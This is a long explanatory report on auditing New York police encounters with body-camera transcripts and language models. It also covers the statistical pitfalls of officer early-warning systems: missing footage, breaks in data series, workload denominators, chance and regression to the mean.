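New York law sorts police encounters into four levels. At Level 1 an officer asks for information. At Level 2 the officer may ask accusatory questions, but the person is free to leave. Level 3 is a stop, which requires reasonable suspicion of a crime, and officers must file a report on it. Level 4 is an arrest or a summons. If an officer labels a stop Level 2, nobody is likely to check whether the suspicion was reasonable. In 2013 a federal court found that New York City's police had been making unconstitutional stops and profiling people by race, and it ordered the reforms that the monitor oversees.

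The team used three samples. The first contained 1,702 encounters from March to May 2022. Two retired New York judges had reviewed each one and decided whether it was a stop and, if so, whether it was constitutional, with a third settling disagreements. The second contained 1,156 recordings from 2022 to 2024 that officers had labelled Level 2. Two experts on the monitor's team had decided which were really stops. The third contained 3,695 recordings of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had reported asking for consent to a search.

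The accuracy figures in the table come from balanced data. The team discarded cases until each task had equal numbers of both kinds, so that guessing would score 50%. This makes the tasks easy to compare, but the balanced data don't reflect how rare the important cases are. The judges found an undocumented stop in about 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled as low-level. In 1,000 such encounters, a model that classified 72.9% of both stops and non-stops correctly would flag 22 of the 30 stops and 263 encounters that were not stops, for a precision of about 8%. The same calculation for unconstitutional stops, which were 18.4% of the stops the judges reviewed, gives a precision of about 36%.

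So the score is not a reliable judgment of a single encounter. The judges also had more information, since they watched the video and read the police reports, while the model had only a transcript.

### Choosing which recordings to watch

A weak classifier can still rank recordings usefully. The monitor's team had watched a random sample of 1,156 recordings and found 216 undocumented stops, or 18.7%. That rate is far above the judges' 3%, probably because the judges' sample also included Level 1 encounters. The Stanford team then asked what would have happened if the reviewers had started with the recordings the model scored highest.

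Of the 300 top-ranked recordings, 109 (36.3%) showed undocumented stops. These were half of all the undocumented stops the monitor's team had found, and finding them would have taken about a quarter of the work. A random sample of 300 would have contained about 56. Using only the recordings nearest the top of the list, reviewers could have found 30% of the stops, and about half of the recordings they checked would have shown one.

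The other 107 stops were spread across the remaining 856 recordings, about one in eight. The team suggests that in many of these the evidence was visual, such as several officers standing around someone and leaving no room to walk off. Reviewers who watched only the top of the list would keep missing officers who detain people without saying much. They would also be unable to tell whether the department is improving, since only a random sample shows how common undocumented stops are. The team therefore suggests reviewing both the top of the list and a random sample.

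Reviewers' decisions can also improve the model, especially their labels for recordings it scores near the borderline. But the model will improve only on the kinds of encounter that reviewers label, so if they review only recordings with high or uncertain scores, it will learn little about quiet detentions.

The study's projection for the whole city is much less secure than the audit result. The team estimates that nearly all of the top 3% of recordings might be undocumented stops, which would be 5,490 of the 183,000 low-level recordings made each month in 2025. The estimate rests on the seven recordings at the top of the list, all of them correct. But those seven are 3% of the 216 undocumented stops and only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. If the judges' rate of 3% holds across the city, there would be only about 5,490 undocumented stops a month, and the model would have to put nearly every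 one of them at the top. In an essay for Vital City, the researchers write that reviewing even the top 1% would probably uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month, but 1% of 183,000 is only 1,830.

### Differences by race

The team also compared scores by the race of the person officers approached. Among encounters labelled Level 1 or 2, the model's estimated probability that an encounter was a stop was 5 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for White people and those of other races. The gap remained after the team adjusted for gender, borough and local crime. In the unconstitutional-stop model, the gap was small for stops that officers had reported, and the team could not distinguish it from zero after the same adjustments. For unreported stops, the gap was 17 points for Hispanic people and 22 for Black people.

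One reading is that officers speak to Black and Hispanic people more as if they were detaining them, and that the worst stops are the ones officers don't report. Or the model may be responding to how people of different races talk. The transcripts mix officers' words with civilians', and one of the phrases that counted towards an undocumented stop was "ain't got nothing", which a civilian probably said.

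To check this, the team trained a second set of models only on encounters with Black people, so that the models could not learn to treat Black speech in general as a sign of a stop. The gap for low-level encounters was still about 7 points, and the gaps for unreported stops fell to 12.5 points for Hispanic people and 14.9 for Black people. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a phrase could still be a sign of a stop among Black speakers and be rarer among White speakers, who might say the same thing in other words. That would produce a gap even if there were no difference in what officers said. Speech recognition may also make more mistakes with some groups than others. Accurate speaker labels would allow a much better test because the team could score only the officers' words.

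### Asking for consent to search

Some questions can be answered by searching transcripts for particular words, without a trained model. New York's patrol guide suggests that officers seeking consent to a search say that they can search only if the person consents, ask whether the person understands, and then ask to search. In the 1,770 stops in which officers had reported asking for consent, the team found "search" in 46.0%, "consent" in 12.7%, and "you understand" in 20.8%. All three occurred in 3.2%, counting words spoken by anyone. After allowing for words that the software missed, the team estimates that at least three-quarters of these stops did not include the word "consent".

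Officers more often asked whether they could "check" (36.7%) or whether the person would "mind" (16.8%). The second wording is a bad one because the answer can be ambiguous. A "no" to "Do you mind if I search you?" may mean agreement or refusal, and in the transcripts, some people who clearly meant to refuse said "no" and others said "yes". Officers used "mind" in 20.6% of these stops when the person was Black and in 15.3% when the person was not.

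A transcript can also contradict an officer's report. In about 2.7% of the stops, or roughly 48, someone, nearly always a civilian, said "don't consent", "no consent" or "not consent". Officers had recorded consent as given in 51% of those stops. A few people may have refused at first and agreed later, so someone needs to watch each recording, but there are few enough to make that easy.

These results reflect the department more than any individual officer. A rule that flagged officers for leaving out the suggested words would flag nearly everyone, so the sensible response is to retrain the whole force.

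### Research on traffic stops

The New York study grew out of earlier work by many of the same people. In *Language from Police Body Camera Footage Shows Racial Disparities in Officer Respect* (2017), Voigt and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 traffic stops in Oakland, California. They had people judge short excerpts of officers' speech, used those judgements to identify which features sound respectful or disrespectful, and then measured these features by computer across the stops. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to White ones, even after the researchers allowed for the circumstances of the stop.

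Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*, asked whether an officer's opening words could show how a stop would end. They studied one month of traffic stops of Black drivers in a medium-sized US city and called a stop escalated if it ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest. They removed two stops that involved force and nine in which the officer's first words gave away the outcome, which left 577 stops, 81 of them escalated. Two assistants who did not know the outcomes read the officer's first 45 words in each stop, about 27 seconds on average, and counted acts such as greeting the driver, giving an order or stating the reason for the stop.

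Officers opened with an order in 22% of the stops that escalated and 8% of the others. They gave no reason for the stop in 38% of the escalated stops and 15% of the others. Drivers did not seem to have caused the difference, since none of them refused an order or a question in these opening moments. A fine-tuned language model, using only the officer's first 45 words, predicted whether stops it had not seen would escalate with 70.8% accuracy on balanced data. Rho and colleagues also played clips to 188 Black men and asked them to imagine being the driver. The men expected worse outcomes from the stops that had escalated, and worried more that the officer would use force.

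The opening words predict the outcome but may not cause it. Some officers may have decided to search the car before they reached the window, and chosen their words accordingly. Rho and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for the legal reason the officer recorded, but they acknowledge that a broken tail light can be a pretext and that nobody can know an officer's full motive. If the decision came first, teaching officers to open more politely would make the stop less frightening without preventing the search. Of the 76 searches in the study, 62 found nothing incriminating.

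### An encounter that escalates and an officer who does

An encounter escalates when it moves from talk to a search, handcuffs or force. An officer's behaviour escalates when the rate or severity of such events rises over time by more than workload and chance can explain. Suppose an officer named Hale makes ten traffic stops a month on the day shift, one of which ends in handcuffs, then moves to the night shift and makes 20, four of which do. Hale may be speaking to drivers exactly as before. Hale's language might also turn harsher month by month while no stop ends badly, which is the early sign an early-warning system is meant to catch.

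Rho and colleagues' results apply only to individual stops. According to WYSU (2023), about 200 officers made the stops, so the average officer made fewer than three, and Rho said the pattern did not come from just a few officers. An officer's first 45 words might help a supervisor pick stops to watch, but the study provides no evidence on whether officers who often open with orders go on to do anything worse.

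A later study in Oakland came closer to measuring change in officers, and it shows how hard such change is to measure. After the 2017 findings, the department added a module on respectful traffic stops to a four-hour training course. The module taught officers to introduce themselves, give the reason for the stop early, reassure the driver, express concern for the driver's safety and use formal titles. In *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. They used word lists to detect three of the five habits and had people code the other two from professional transcripts.

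Officers used about three of the five habits per stop before the training and 3.4 after it. They became about twice as likely to use all five in a stop. They expressed reassurance and concern for safety more often, and may have given the reason for the stop more often, but they were no more likely to introduce themselves or use formal titles. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes in those weeks could have contributed.

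The evidence was weaker when Camp and colleagues compared each officer's stops with that officer's own earlier stops. The estimated change was still positive, but it could have been due to chance (P = 0.118). Of the 122 officers, 68 appeared only before the training or only after it, including 45 who had made only one stop in the sample. That left 54 officers with stops both before and after the training. The overall improvement could therefore come partly from a change in who was making stops. An early-warning system has to make this same comparison for each officer.

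Suppose an officer who used to give no reason for 15% of stops now gives none for 25%. As a rough estimate, an analyst would need about 250 stops from before the change and 250 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. The officers in the Oakland sample averaged five stops in eight weeks, and at that pace 250 stops would take more than seven years. A traffic enforcement officer would reach 250 much sooner. A department could also include other kinds of encounter, but it would then have to account for people speaking differently at a burglary than at a traffic stop.

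### Testing whether language predicts misconduct

None of these studies added up language scores for each officer over time and tested whether they predicted later misconduct. In the report that Denerstein filed, the Stanford team suggests that frequent commands, missing consent language and other signs of escalation could serve as "leading indicators" for New York's early intervention programme, which currently reacts to events such as complaints and adverse findings. The team cites no test of this. A department that bought a product because of the audit result would have evidence about which recordings to review, but not about which officers are at risk of misconduct.

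The data for a proper test may already exist. The same team has worked on more than 1.3 million videos from thousands of officers in two large California cities, whose police departments gave it full access to years of footage.

Researchers would start with the easiest test, which needs no misconduct data. They would score each officer's odd-numbered and even-numbered weeks separately and check whether the two scores agree. If they don't, the score mostly reflects which calls the officer happened to take, and further testing would be pointless. If they do, the researchers would compare officers who do similar work, because an officer's score could also be consistent because of a long posting to a difficult district.

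The main test would follow officers over several years and check whether the model's scores from one period predicted what happened in the next, such as sustained complaints or stops that a judge found unconstitutional. The researchers would fix the model in advance and train it on other officers' recordings, so that it could not succeed by recognising a particular officer's way of talking. They would need speaker labels good enough to separate Hale's words from a partner's, and cameras that were on at the start of each encounter, since the opening words matter so much.

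A test of scores based on officers' language would have to keep the scores hidden from everyone in the department. If supervisors watched more footage of officers with high scores, they would find more misconduct among them, and the score would look accurate even if it were useless. The test would also have to show that language adds information to what the department already counts. If the officers who use harsh language already have three complaints each, the department can find them without transcribing anything.

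Even a score that passed might stop working once officers knew about it. The Stanford team warns that an organisation can end up pursuing a measure instead of what it stands for. Hale could learn to open every encounter with a greeting and a reason and still shove the teenager against the wall. A department using such a score would therefore have to keep checking it against randomly chosen recordings.

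## Finding the gaps in the record

Every detector and language model described so far needs a recording. If Hale's camera was off in August, no software will find the shove, and Hale's record for that month will look like that of an officer who had nothing to report. Before a department compares Hale with other officers, or Hale's spring record with the autumn one, it has to know how much is missing from each record and why.

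A department can find gaps by listing every encounter that should have left a record and checking whether the record exists. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (2022), in *Managing Body-Worn Cameras*, did this for the police in the Australian state of Victoria. Analysts took dispatch data, which showed each job and the officers who attended it, and matched the jobs against the camera files' metadata, the details that the system stores with each recording. Any job without a matching file is a gap. The check doesn't require anyone to watch video, so a department could run it every night on every job.

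Dispatch data cover only the work that dispatchers assign. Officers also start encounters themselves, as Hale did in August, and those need checking most. Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, audited New York street stops from the last quarter of 2025 and judged 83% of officer-initiated stops lawful, compared with 95% of stops that followed a 911 or 311 call. A department has to start from other records to check these encounters, and each pair of records it compares can reveal a different gap.

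| Start from | Look for | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatched jobs | A camera file from each officer who attended | Camera off, footage deleted, or footage filed under another officer |
| Recordings labelled as casual encounters | Signs that officers detained someone | A stop with no stop report |
| Recordings of stops and arrests | Force | Force with no force report |
| Force reports | Video and sound of the moment of force | Late start, muted sound or no recording |
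| Complaints | Any other record of the encounter | An encounter that officers never logged |

Whether a check finds unreported stops depends heavily on which records it starts from. Denerstein (2024), in *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD* (a Terry stop is one in which police detain a person on suspicion), found that two of the department's own checks had mostly failed to catch unreported stops. One searched radio traffic for possible stops, and the other started from arrest reports. Both would miss a stop that the officer never mentions on the radio and that ends without an arrest.

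Comparing two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose officers file 60 force reports in a month. Reviewers check the month's footage and find 50 uses of force, 40 of which officers had reported. Officers report about 80% of the force that cameras capture. If they report the same share of the force that cameras miss, the 60 reports are 80% of the total, which is 75. The two records together contain 70 incidents, so about five appear in neither. This assumes that reporting and recording are unrelated. An officer who wants to hide an incident may leave the camera off and skip the report, so the number missing from both records is probably higher.

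### The audits of undocumented stops in New York

Few if any departments have had their unreported stops measured as closely as New York's. Each quarter in 2023, the New York monitor's team drew 225 video recordings that officers had labelled as investigative encounters: 50 at Level 1, 100 at Level 2, 25 at Level 3 (the label for a stop) and 50 with no level. The team picked out the recordings that seemed to show a stop, the department gave its view and looked for a stop report, and the team made the final decision. In 2022 it found 121 stops, of which 38 (31%) had no report. In 2023 it found 125, of which 51 (41%) had none. In Vital City, the Stanford researchers put the unreported share in recent years at 27% to 41%.

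In 2023, officers reported 62 of the 64 stops that they had labelled as stops. They reported a much smaller share of the stops that they had logged as something milder. The team found 52 stops among 400 Level 2 recordings, and officers had reported nine of them. Some officers may have thought the person was free to go, and others may have wanted to avoid the form. A system that counts stops from stop reports would miss the unreported stops in either case.

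Specialised units that look for crime on their own initiative reported a smaller share of their stops than patrol officers did. In 2023 the Neighborhood Safety Teams had reports for 7 of 15 stops and the Public Safety Teams for 16 of 34, both less than half, while patrol officers had reports for 50 of 76. (The monitor's text gives 18 of 34, but its percentage, 47.1%, fits 16. With either number, the three groups' reports don't add up exactly to the year's total of 74.) Because the Neighborhood Safety Teams' figure rests on only 15 stops, their true unreported share could be from about 30% to 75%. The two units together left about 26 of 49 stops unreported, against 26 of 76 on patrol, a difference at the edge of what chance would usually produce.

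These percentages describe the sample, which the team had filled with Level 2 recordings because it expected to find mislabelled stops there. Officers made almost four million Level 1 recordings in 2023, and the team watched 200. In October 2026 the NYPD Monitor published a corrected report that weights each label by how often officers use it. In 2025 officers failed to report 26% of the sampled stops and an estimated 18% of stops citywide, or over 5,500 stops.

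Weighting also removes the apparent improvement from 2024 to 2025. Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, put the share of sampled stops with a report at 61% in 2024, and the final sample figure for 2025 was 74%. The weighted share was 82% in both years.

The citywide total is still uncertain. The Legal Aid Society, in *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops*, gave a figure nearly twice the monitor's corrected estimate, apparently taken from the monitor's original report. The Stanford team's projection implied about 5,490 recordings of undocumented stops a month, while the monitor estimates roughly that many stops a year. Many stops are filmed by several cameras, but even at five recordings per stop, the projection would be more than double the monitor's figure.

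An audit of this size can't show which officers fail to report stops. In the third quarter of 2022, officers reported 22 of the 28 stops in the sample (79%), and two quarters later they reported 7 of 17 (41%). Those samples cover the whole force, so a figure for one precinct would mean very little. The audits also leave out every stop that no camera recorded, and Denerstein sees no practical way to count those.

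### Cameras off, late or muted

Auditors can estimate how often cameras stay off, at least for calls from the public. In Atlanta, city auditors found video for 88% of encounters in 2024, up from 33% in 2016 to 2018 (Bunch, *Atlanta police are better at using body cameras*, 2025). About 20% started late or ended early (Officer.com, *Audit*, 2025). If that means 20% of the recordings, only about 70% of encounters have complete video. In Rochester, New York, cameras were on in about 92% of traffic stops, against a goal of 95% (Rochester Beacon, *New dashboard gives insight into RPD traffic stops*, 2025). With 2,000 to 3,000 stops a quarter, about 160 to 240 stops each quarter have no video.

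The Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) audited four Philadelphia districts. In the 22nd District, it drew a random sample of 125 incidents from April and June 2025. Of these, 83 required footage and officers had recorded 23, or 28%, the lowest rate of the four districts, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the 15th District, the commission found many officers proficient, but some had patrolled with their cameras completely off and so failed to record incidents that escalated quickly. Many body cameras keep a short rolling buffer on standby, which saves the seconds before the officer presses record. A camera with no power has no buffer, and presumably a holster sensor can't start it either.

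A high recording rate can also reflect which stops the auditors checked. In New York, 96% of audited stops in late 2025 had a complete recording, up from 90% a year earlier. But the audit drew on stops officers had reported, and an officer who reports a stop has probably also switched on the camera.

A recording may lack the picture or sound needed to assess an officer's conduct. An opinion piece on rabble.ca describes a Toronto police audit of 254 recordings in which officers had obscured, muted or failed to activate their cameras. Software that scores officers' language would find no harsh words in a muted recording and could count it as polite. Similarly, video detectors will find fewer drawn guns on the night shift because dark footage shows less. Each recording therefore needs a status showing whether its picture and sound are usable, so that analysts don't mistake missing information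 for the absence of an event.

Deleting footage can make an officer seem to get worse. Most departments discard footage after 90 days unless it belongs to an investigation, according to Princeton Engineering, which cites the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organisation. Suppose Hale's flag in October leads the department to search all of Hale's remaining footage for unreported force. The search reaches back only to July, so it might find the shove in August but could not find one in April. Hale's record would then contain only reported force for the spring, but both reported and unreported force from July onwards.

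Unreported force is the most important gap in an early-warning system's data, and departments seem to check for it least. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) recommended that the police watch a sample of Level 2 and Level 3 recordings to see whether officers had used force and filed the required report. The department indicated that it already made sure officers report all force, but it left the recommended check "under consideration".

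Without routine matching, a department may find a gap only by accident. *Failure to activate*, by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, describes a police lieutenant who tried to retrieve an officer's footage for an arson and attempted-homicide case and found none. Other videos were apparently missing too.

### Crediting an event to the right officer

Several cameras often record the same encounter. The consent-search sample in Voigt, Camp and colleagues' *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning to Analyze Investigative Encounters* had about two recordings for each stop, so software that counted searches by recording would count many of them twice. Estimates of the number of stops therefore depend on how many officers are assumed to be at each scene. The rates in the monitor's 2024 report implied about 66,000 recordings of stops in 2023 that officers had labelled Level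 1 or left unlabelled. Denerstein assumed five officers at each scene and estimated about 13,000 stops. Assuming two would give about 33,000.

When officers work with partners, a system can miss what one officer did or attribute it to the other. Suppose Hale and a partner, Ortiz, chase a man down an alley, and Ortiz catches him, punches him and writes the only report. A system that counts reports would attribute the chase and the punch to Ortiz and nothing to Hale. A system that counts recordings could attribute the chase to both officers, but it could also attribute the punch to Hale if Hale's camera filmed it.

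The department can avoid this by storing the incident once and adding a line for each officer, recording that Hale ran and that Ortiz ran and used force. Each line should include its source, such as a report, Hale's camera or a reviewer. Analysts then count lines to compare officers, and count incidents to compare districts or years.

Officers can also pick up the wrong camera, or borrow one when a battery dies, and the system may then file the footage under the camera's usual owner. If a camera records on a day when its owner was on leave, someone else was wearing it. Checking recordings against the duty roster each night would catch that case, but not a swap between two officers on the same shift.

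### Gaps that go with misconduct

The evidence suggests that many gaps in the footage fall on the encounters an early-warning system most needs. Such gaps could favour some officers, whereas random ones would only make comparisons between officers less precise. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general reviewed 53 serious force cases and found 218 officers who should have recorded. Seven never did and 41 started late without justification, 22% in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021). In Suffolk County, New York, the Human Rights Commission reviewed 268 internal affairs cases from the year to May 2025 and found 83 incidents in which officers had not activated cameras, Newsday reported. In its next report, the commission found that officers had not followed the camera rules in more than half of the investigations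 it reviewed, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers*.

These figures don't prove that officers switch cameras off to hide what they do. A fight can start before an officer reaches the button, and most of the failures in Los Angeles were late starts. Clear video may also settle some complaints early, which would leave a larger share of cases without video among those a commission reviews. Whatever the motive, a system that relies on these cameras could miss fights and complaints more often than quiet calls.

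Missing video also makes complaints harder to substantiate. In Suffolk, internal affairs found complaints unsubstantiated because video or sound was missing, and the commission would not agree with those findings. An officer whose camera was off is therefore less likely to receive a sustained complaint, which a forecasting model might be trained to predict. Researchers have used Chicago data to test how well forecasts work when complaint data is noisy, but missing video is a more serious problem because a model could learn to rate officers who leave their cameras off as low risk.

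Missing records can also hide bias. Peter Zimroth, the monitor in New York before Denerstein, warned that undocumented stops might undermine the statistical tests for racial disparity, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *Monitor* (2021). The Stanford team's later results support his concern, since the large racial differences in its constitutionality scores appeared among unreported stops.

### Two officers with ten uses of force each

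Reyes and Novak are invented officers who work the same shift in the same district. Each makes 100 arrests in a year and uses force ten times. Reyes switches on the camera and files a report every time, while Novak does so only four times. Their department flags any officer with six or more recorded uses of force in a year, so it flags Reyes but not Novak.

| | Reyes | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Actual uses of force | 10 | 10 |
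| Uses of force on record | 10 | 4 |
| Recorded force per 100 arrests | 10 | 4 |
| Result | Flag | No flag |

Reyes has two and a half times as many reported force incidents as Novak. Adjusting for workload doesn't change that ratio, because the two have the same workload. Reyes may conclude that careful reporting is a disadvantage, especially if flags carry penalties. And if Novak's six missing incidents were the worst ones, a supervisor who watched all the footage of Novak's reported incidents would see only four unremarkable arrests.

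The department might try to correct the counts by dividing each one by the officer's reporting rate. Dividing Novak's four reports by 40% gives ten, the right answer, but nobody knows that the rate is 40%. Suppose auditors use complaints and colleagues' cameras to find five of Novak's uses of force, two of which Novak had reported. The estimated rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%, which puts the corrected count anywhere from five to more than 30. That range is too wide to rank Novak against Reyes, but it does show that Novak's count of four can't be trusted, so the department should stop comparing the two officers' counts.

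Suppose a new sergeant then persuades Novak to report every use of force. The following year Novak's record has ten uses of force, up from four, an apparent increase of 150% even though Novak's behavior has not changed.

### Breaks in the series

Statisticians call such a change in counting method a break in the series. The figures before and after it measure different things under the same name. New York's stop reports contain a large one. By the monitor's weighted estimates, officers reported 60% of stops in 2022 and 82% in 2024. A precinct that made 100 stops in each year would have filed 60 reports and then 82, a 37% rise even though the number of stops stayed the same. A new law may be part of the reason. Since July 2024 officers have also had to report Level 1 and Level 2 encounters, so mislabelling a stop as one of these saves them less paperwork than before.

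Changes in equipment and rules can also change the counts when officers' conduct stays the same. In Atlanta, cameras now start automatically when an officer draws a gun or turns on a patrol car's lights and sirens, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Police body camera audit*. The video there will therefore contain more drawn guns than before, even if officers draw no more often. Katz and colleagues (2022) found in *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* that department policy was key to whether officers switched on their cameras, so a rewritten policy could change a whole force's numbers at once. Suffolk's internal affairs bureau has agreed to treat a failure to activate a camera as a separate allegation, and an officer's count of allegations there may rise for conduct that the old count left out.

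Reorganisations break the data series for individual units. New York abolished its Public Safety Teams in November 2025 and replaced some of them with Neighborhood Safety Teams. In September 2025, its Community Response Teams, another specialised unit, became a single citywide command that fell outside routine audits. The department did not audit the citywide team's stops between March 2023 and March 2026, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*. A chart of audit findings for that team should be blank for those three years, because a line at zero would suggest that audits had found nothing.

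Police records can change simply because senior officials are paying attention to them. Senior New York officials called in the commanders of southern Brooklyn three times between December 2024 and March 2025 over missing stop reports and other failures. By the third meeting, reviewers found only two encounters, 1% of those they checked, that lacked a stop report or a consent form. An analyst who didn't know about the meetings might have mistaken the extra paperwork for a sudden rise in aggressive policing.

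A break in the record is easy to overlook when detection software causes it, because a supplier can update a model overnight. If the new version finds 60 chases in recordings where the old one found 40, every officer's count could jump by about half that week. To measure the jump, the department should run both versions on the same recordings for a few months. It should also keep a fixed set of recordings, exempt from the 90-day rule, for testing every later version. The department can use the ratio between the two versions' counts to adjust its total, but using it to adjust one officer's count is unsafe, because a new version may improve most on dark footage and so raise night-shift officers' counts more than others'.

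The department needs a log of each break that gives the date, the change, the officers affected and the likely direction of the effect. Charts should have a vertical line at that date, and the software should block comparisons across it unless someone has measured the overlap. After a break with no overlap, a system that looks back 12 months has no valid comparison for a year. Breaks tend to show in the data because many officers' figures move at the same time. A break that affects a single squad, such as when a new sergeant insists on reports, looks much more like escalation and may appear only in the log.

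### Checks before comparing officers

A department should not rank officers, or say that one has escalated and another has not, until it can answer yes to each of the following questions. Meanwhile, it can still use its recordings to choose what people should watch. It can also act on the gaps. For example, Novak's missing reports are a good reason for a sergeant to talk to Novak.

- Can it state, for each officer, what share of encounters has a complete recording with usable picture and sound, using a list that the officer didn't write?
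- Are those shares close enough? If force goes missing at the same rate as other encounters, a gap of ten percentage points changes a count of ten by about one, which is small beside ordinary chance. If force goes missing more often, the tolerance has to be tighter, so the department needs a separate figure for encounters that involve force.
- Have people outside the officer's chain of command watched a random sample of recordings, including those with casual labels, for stops and force that nobody reported? In late 2025 New York's first-line supervisors approved 98% of stops. The monitor judged 9% of the same stops unlawful.
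- Does each incident appear once, with a separate line for what each officer did, and has someone checked a sample of those lines against the video?
- Did the department extract its counts before it deleted the footage, and does it look back equally far for every officer and every period?
- Is the comparison period free of unmeasured breaks?
- Has each officer seen the record and had a chance to correct it? Reyes might not find a mistake, but Hale would know whether the punch in the alley belonged to Ortiz.

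## Telling escalation from workload and chance

Even when the record is complete, a rising count of incidents is weak evidence that an officer's behavior has changed. An officer who used force twice last year and five times this year may have worked a busier shift or, by chance, met more people who fought back.

### Choosing what to divide by

The usual correction for workload is to turn the count into a rate:

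rate = events ÷ exposure

The difficulty is choosing the measure of exposure. Two hypothetical officers each used force five times in a year of 200 shifts. Officer A stopped 500 people and arrested 25, while Officer B stopped 100 and arrested 50.

| Force per 100 | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops | 1 | 5 |
| Arrests | 20 | 10 |

Officers A and B have the same incident rate per shift, but B's rate looks five times as high per stop, and A's looks twice as high per arrest. Each of these rates leaves out relevant information.

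Counting force per shift treats a quiet Tuesday morning like a Saturday night outside the bars. Counting it per stop comes closer to covering only the moments when force could happen, but officers choose whom to stop. If an officer stops hundreds of people without good reason, those extra stops make the officer look gentler. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), a study of racial disparity in force, describes a related problem. Police records include only the encounters that became stops, so bias in whom officers stop can hide a disparity in how they use force.

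Arrests have the same weakness, and officers can manipulate them more easily. One department described earlier flags anyone who uses force at least once for every five arrests. Officer A is exactly at that limit, and ten extra arrests for petty offences would lower the rate to one in seven. Force can also cause an arrest, since a struggle may end in a charge of resisting. Hale's shove in August led to no arrest, so counting it would increase the number of uses of force without increasing the number of arrests.

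Shifts are probably the safest denominator to start with because supervisors assign most of them, provided that the department separates them by place and time. The department should also calculate the other rates and distrust any conclusion that holds under only one. Exposure explains only part of the difference between officers. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig found in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024) that activity and assignment account for 41% of the variation in Chicago officers' risk scores for on-duty misconduct. More exposure produces more false alarms as well as more real events, since an officer who makes more recordings gives a detector more chances to raise one.

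### What chance alone produces

Luck makes a large difference when events are rare. The standard tool for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

If 1,000 officers have the same temperament, skill and workload, and each averages two uses of force a year, the formula predicts that in a typical year 135 of them will use no force, 271 will use it once, 271 twice, 180 three times, 90 four times and 53 five times or more. A threshold of five would flag those 53 officers, who differ from their colleagues only in luck. The threshold of three that flagged Hale would flag 323.

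Now suppose one officer does change, and their average doubles from two to four a year. The chance of reaching five in a year is only 37%, so the threshold will probably miss this officer. An officer who hasn't changed but has moved to a unit where four a year is normal has the same chance of being flagged, so the count can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

If 50 of the 1,000 officers had doubled their rate, the threshold would flag about 19 of them and 50 officers whose rate hadn't changed, a precision of 27%.

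Comparing an officer's uses of force with the previous year's can also mislead, because the count varies by chance. Among 1,000 officers whose underlying rate of using force has not changed, about 100 will have at least three more uses of force this year than last, and another 100 will have at least three fewer.

Thresholds in actual use seem to perform poorly too. Katz, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System*, tested the thresholds that the Phoenix police used on more than 2,000 officers between 2016 and 2020, and found that every threshold had low predictive validity.

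### Why flagged officers improve without help

The 53 unlucky officers used force an average of 5.4 times each. Their underlying rate is still two, so next year they will average two, a fall of 63%, and only about three of them will reach five again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever someone selects people for an extreme result that was partly luck.

So if the department sends all 53 officers on a course, their use of force will fall by nearly two-thirds even if the course has no effect. The supervisors will see the improvement, and the officers may well credit the course too.

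The effect casts doubt on much of the evidence that early-warning systems work. Walker and colleagues' 2001 study and several later ones reported that complaints fell by 61% or more in the one to three years after an intervention. Some of that fall may be real, but chance alone produced a 63% fall in the example. Kim, Worden and colleagues reviewed six earlier evaluations. Five reported good results, but all five had either no comparison group or one that differed from the flagged officers in important ways, and none accounted for how active the officers were.

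A fair test of an intervention needs a comparison group of officers with equally bad records. *Intervention With Problem Officers* (Worden, Kim and colleagues, 2013) compared 118 officers who had been through one department's training with 118 matched officers who had not. Complaints and uses of force changed by about the same amount in both groups. The trained officers made fewer arrests afterwards, so a department that tracked only raw counts, rather than rates per arrest, might mistake less police work for better conduct.

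### Comparing officers who do similar work

The first of the better methods replaces a fixed threshold with an expected count, the number of events that colleagues would have had if they had worked the same shifts. For each kind of shift, the department multiplies the number the officer worked by the other officers' average number of events per shift, and then adds up the results:

expected count = sum of (officer's shifts of each kind × colleagues' events per shift of that kind)

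Suppose that Hale worked 70 day shifts and, after the move in May, 130 night shifts in the busiest district. Other officers average one use of force per 100 of those day shifts and two per 100 of those night shifts, so Hale's expected count is 70 × 0.01 + 130 × 0.02, or 3.3. Hale reported three, so the ratio of actual to expected is 0.9, close to average. Counting the shove makes it four, for a ratio of 1.2. By the Poisson formula, an average officer with that workload would have four or more 42% of the time. If the department had assumed day shifts all year, it would have expected two uses of force and judged Hale's reported count 50% too high.

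Shifts should be grouped narrowly enough to make comparisons between officers fair. *A Shared Component Point Process Model for Urban Policing* (2023) describes grouping Chicago records by month, day of the week, shift and beat, so that officers are compared with others on similar patrols. But narrow groups contain few colleagues. An officer on one beat on Saturday nights in July may have only four, and if two of them are rough, a rough officer looks normal. Comparing officers within a group also cannot reveal a problem that a whole unit shares, so the department has to compare units with one another or with other forces as well.

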